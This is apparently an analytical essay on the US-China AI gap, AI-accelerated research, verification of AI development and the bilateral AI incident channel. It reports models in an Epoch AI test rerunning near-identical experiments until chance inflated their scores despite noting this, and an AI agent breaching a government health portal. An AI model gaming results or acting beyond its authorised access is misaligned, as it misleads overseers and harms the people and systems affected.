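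Estimates from 2026 disagree about whether the gap between US and Chinese AI is growing. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model, about eight months behind and concluded that the gap was widening. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index that showed a fairly steady gap. Britain's AISI found that China was catching up. It placed DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

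The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, in which Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Developers may train models on material that resembles the public questions, perhaps without meaning to, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to how models handle new problems.

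Percentages are even harder to interpret. On LiveBench, a public set of tests, a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Bloomberg Intelligence concluded that China was only 3 percent behind, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, as Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports. But in November the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on another index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. That is a gap of 28 percent. Scores are closer together on a test that most good models nearly pass than on one with harder questions.

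Counting months also has a drawback, because a lag measured from past scores can understate how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present score. Suppose the leader gains two points a month and the follower one. If the follower's score today matches the leader's from six months ago, the follower is 12 points behind and needs 12 months to reach the leader's present score. A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), made both calculations in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. Kimi K3 matched American models from about five months earlier. But China would probably need nine to eleven months from the April release of Claude Mythos Preview to match that model.

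All these estimates compare released models, so they miss any that companies are using privately. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three more powerful models between July and October 2026 and used them internally before releasing any. American companies also spend longer on safety testing before a release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the true gap.

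A country's strength in AI also depends on how many copies of a model it can run. Huawei's next AI chip will do 2 quadrillion calculations a second at the low precision that suits running a model, and Nvidia's Rubin chip will do 50 quadrillion. The difference is smaller in memory speed, which often limits how fast a model can answer, but Rubin's memory is still about five times as fast. Even with an equally good model, China would need many more chips to run as many copies.

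China has other strengths, but they seem unlikely to close the gap soon. Qian accepts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but points out that power is little use for AI without advanced chips and memory. Chinese scientists abroad are also not returning in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

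The evidence therefore supports a gap of four to eleven months between American and Chinese models. The gap may be starting to widen, because Washington has restricted Chinese use of foreign datacentres and American companies have made their models harder to distil. Tom's Hardware reports that these changes could widen the gap to about nine months, from between three and six.

### Whether a lead would grow by itself

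A lead of less than a year could become much larger if AI sped up its own development. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better successor without human help, the successor does the same, and so on. Researchers have recently tested how close this is, and their results conflict.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method. They compared the results with a recent human invention that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got the same starting point, no internet access and 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15 percent after a correction for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought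 no real improvement.

Both models also reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, despite acknowledging in their notes that this would inflate the results. Newer models that had probably been trained on descriptions of the human method still couldn't match it. A research director would have to check everything such models produced, which would use up much of the time they save.

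Another test had a similar outcome. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers. The researchers instead gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

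METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to private data and staff. It concluded in November that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI, but warned that this figure was very uncertain.

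These findings are compatible. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and a good assistant can make people much faster without being able to replace them. METR's measure also relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which AI does best, so it may overstate the improvement. The gains look smaller on messier work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, in which the length of task that AI could complete reliably grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts had predicted.

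A doubling of the pace does not prove self-improvement either, because the pace has nearly doubled before. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with new training methods that taught models to reason step by step. Human researchers may now have found another such method, or AI may be starting to improve itself at an ever faster pace. Telling these apart will take another year or two of data, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

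Even a single doubling of pace could widen the gap between the two countries, depending on how soon China speeds up too. In the invented example below, the United States starts seven months ahead and then doubles its pace. The gap is in months of progress at the old pace.

| When China's pace also doubles | Gap now | Gap after one year | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 7 | 7 | 7 |
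| Seven months later | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Never | 7 | 19 | 31 |

In the second row, China is still seven months behind the United States, but each month now brings twice as much progress, so China is twice as far behind in ability. The difference in power can therefore grow even when the gap in months stays the same.

The last row seems unlikely. Chinese developers say their own models already speed up their research, The Decoder reports, and those models are less than a year behind. Anthropic has refused to publish the details of its speed-up, which suggests it sees the second row as a real possibility. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

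METR saw no clear obstacle to continued acceleration over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. If the pace kept doubling, the gap in ability would keep growing even if China stayed seven months behind.

### From better models to more power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use. He argues that the country that gains most from such a technology is the one that spreads it furthest through its economy, and that spreading it takes decades. He doubts that inventing a technology first is what makes a country powerful.

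Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, for example, and Europe had most of the best scientists. But the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through more of its industries, and it became the leading economic power. In the 1980s Japan took over much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, because computers spread more widely through American industry. Ding thinks the successful countries trained many ordinary engineers who could apply the technology, and that this mattered more than having a few brilliant inventors.

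If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in the best models would matter little. Power would shift between countries over decades, giving rivals time to adjust the terms of their bargain. Ding has also argued that China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them, so its economy may benefit from AI more slowly than one would expect from its best models.

Current models seem hard to put to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on its index.

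Armies differ in how quickly they can use a new technology. Suppose American forces need 48 months to build a new model's abilities into their weapons and Chinese forces need 36. If China is seven months behind in models, it will still have weapons with those abilities five months before the United States. But if both countries need only a month to turn a new model into a hacking tool, the United States will be the only one of the two with that tool for seven months.

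The example also suggests that Ding's theory is weakest for capabilities that don't depend on wide adoption of AI. A small government team with enough computing power could break into a rival's networks even if AI hadn't spread through the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues would add that a single breakthrough, such as a way to track every submarine, might upset the nuclear balance before most factories had adopted AI.

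AI might also speed up its own adoption. Manufacturers had to wait for people to learn how to redesign factories around electric motors. AI agents that can write software and train staff may shorten a similar delay for AI and reduce the advantage of having more engineers. Ding's theory also rests mainly on three industrial revolutions, too few to show that the next one will be similar.

China may not be the slow adopter this time. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 costs less than a tenth as much to use as Fable 5, and firms can run it on their own computers. In 2025 the Chinese government set targets for spreading AI through most of the economy by 2030. But Qian warns that Americans often mistake China's stated ambitions for achievements.

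The case for a sudden shift in power is therefore strongest in cyber conflict, where adoption is quick. The best model that anyone can download, China's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A lead that long could matter greatly in a crisis, though hacking alone would not decide a war over Taiwan.

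### What rivals could check

A shift in power need not cause war if the side that gains can make a believable promise not to exploit it. Such promises are easier to believe when the other side can check that they are being kept, and some parts of AI development are much more visible than others.

Large datacentres are the easiest to see. One with 100,000 advanced chips can use about 150 megawatts of power, as much as a small city, and needs cooling equipment that shows up in satellite pictures. Chips are harder to follow once they leave the factory, but only a few companies can make the best ones. A government with access to those companies' sales records could estimate how many chips each country has. Smuggled and rented chips would make the estimate less accurate.

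As Brundage noted, outsiders can't easily tell what those chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on. Developers would record how they trained each model, and inspectors would check whether the fingerprints on a random sample of chips matched those records. The sample could be fairly small. If 1 percent of a country's chips were doing forbidden work, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

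This works only if inspectors know about all the chips and the chips can be trusted. American officials would worry that China had altered the chips, and Chinese officials would worry that American chips were recording more than they should.

Changes in how companies train models have also made forbidden work easier to hide. Developers used to spend most of their computing power on pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text in one long run on many connected chips. According to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Qian cites, pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing is projected to fall from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent in late 2026, while the share for later training, which improves a model's skills through practice, is projected to rise from 5 to 55 percent. Developers can divide this later training into smaller pieces that run in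 different places, and much of it involves running the model on tasks, which looks like ordinary use.

Better methods and finished models are almost impossible to track. A clever training method may fit in a few pages of notes. Kimi K3, by far the largest model available for download, has 2.8 trillion adjustable numbers, but at one byte each they would fit on a portable drive. Inspectors could count every datacentre in a country and still not know which models were running in them.

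METR's work at Anthropic suggests that even a welcome inspector can learn only a limited amount. Its researchers had the company's private test scores and could interview its staff, yet they could say only that progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Anthropic then removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Chinese and American inspectors in each other's laboratories would see less than METR did, and the two sides would trust each other less.

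### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Shortly before Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. The two governments have not tried to negotiate anything as demanding as inspections.

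*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes what each government announced after the two presidents met. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, with another exchange of views by November. It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government said that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI must stay under human control.

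The White House gave no date for opening the channel. It also didn't say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to reveal, as the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

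In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Hal Brands, one of the scholars who think China has peaked, called that summit "ridiculous" in AEI's *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict’s Future* (2026) and argued that it distracted from great powers' proxy wars.

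Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before such a channel could work, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computers in either country without permission. Australia has already reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal.

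Lonergan considers these arrangements confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and make accidents less likely to escalate. They are not arms control, because they include no inspections or penalties, limit neither country's progress and leave the balance of power unchanged. But Lonergan thinks they could still be useful, as similar measures were between the United States and the Soviet Union.

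Others recommend equally modest aims. Tsinghua CISS, a university security institute in Beijing, suggests starting with the misuse of AI by criminals or terrorists, which both governments want to prevent. Brookings proposes regular meetings between technical experts and would postpone limits on AI until the two sides trust each other more. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the present relationship allows. He argued that China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

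### Why a warning is not a promise

A channel for reporting incidents addresses the danger that one government will mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent shuts down several Chinese hospitals, and Beijing thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Washington did it deliberately. Washington then sends a notice saying that an American company lost control of the agent. Washington would certainly send this notice after an accident, but it might also send it as a lie after a deliberate attack. The table shows what Beijing should believe after reading the notice.

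| How often Washington would send this notice after a deliberate attack | Chance that the attack was deliberate |
|---|---|
| Always | 60% |
| Half the time | 43% |
| One time in ten | 13% |

Beijing would learn nothing from a notice that took no effort to fake. To be convincing, a notice would have to include details that are hard to invent, such as the agent's records or the company's name, which are the details governments and companies least want to share. Triolo likewise thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

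The channel also has to stay open in a crisis. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum modelled partly on the two countries' regular military talks about safety at sea. They think such talks last when they are frequent, narrow and useful to both sides. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. It could do the same with an AI channel.

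Even a perfect communication channel would not solve the commitment problem. In the example of preventive war, the declining state attacked because nobody could hold its rival to a generous deal afterwards, even though neither side had misread anything. More openness could make things worse. If an American company reported losing control of a model far more capable than any that China knew about, Beijing would learn that the incident was an accident, but also that China was further behind than it had thought.

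A promise to slow down would address the problem more directly. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the leading companies to slow their work so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported this, but Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Amodei argued that the United States could slow down only by as much as it leads, or China would overtake it. Estimates of the lead range from four months to almost a year, so nobody knows how much time that allows. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, none had a clear answer. A government that always wants a bigger lead first will never slow down, so its rival has no reason to believe a promise that it will.

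A joint slowdown would avoid this difficulty, but each side would be tempted to cheat. Monitoring can discourage cheating if the other side can notice and respond before the cheater benefits. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked this way. It lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year, and inspectors would probably have noticed the attempt well before then.

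AI companies could restart a paused training run within hours. A limit on chips or datacentres would be slower to reverse, because a country that had given up half its computing power would need many months to rebuild it, and the building work would be visible. But better methods could still get more out of the same chips, and the two countries would find it hard to agree on a fixed ratio while one has far more computing power than the other. Neither government has proposed such a limit. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails to AI because he wanted to preserve America's lead.
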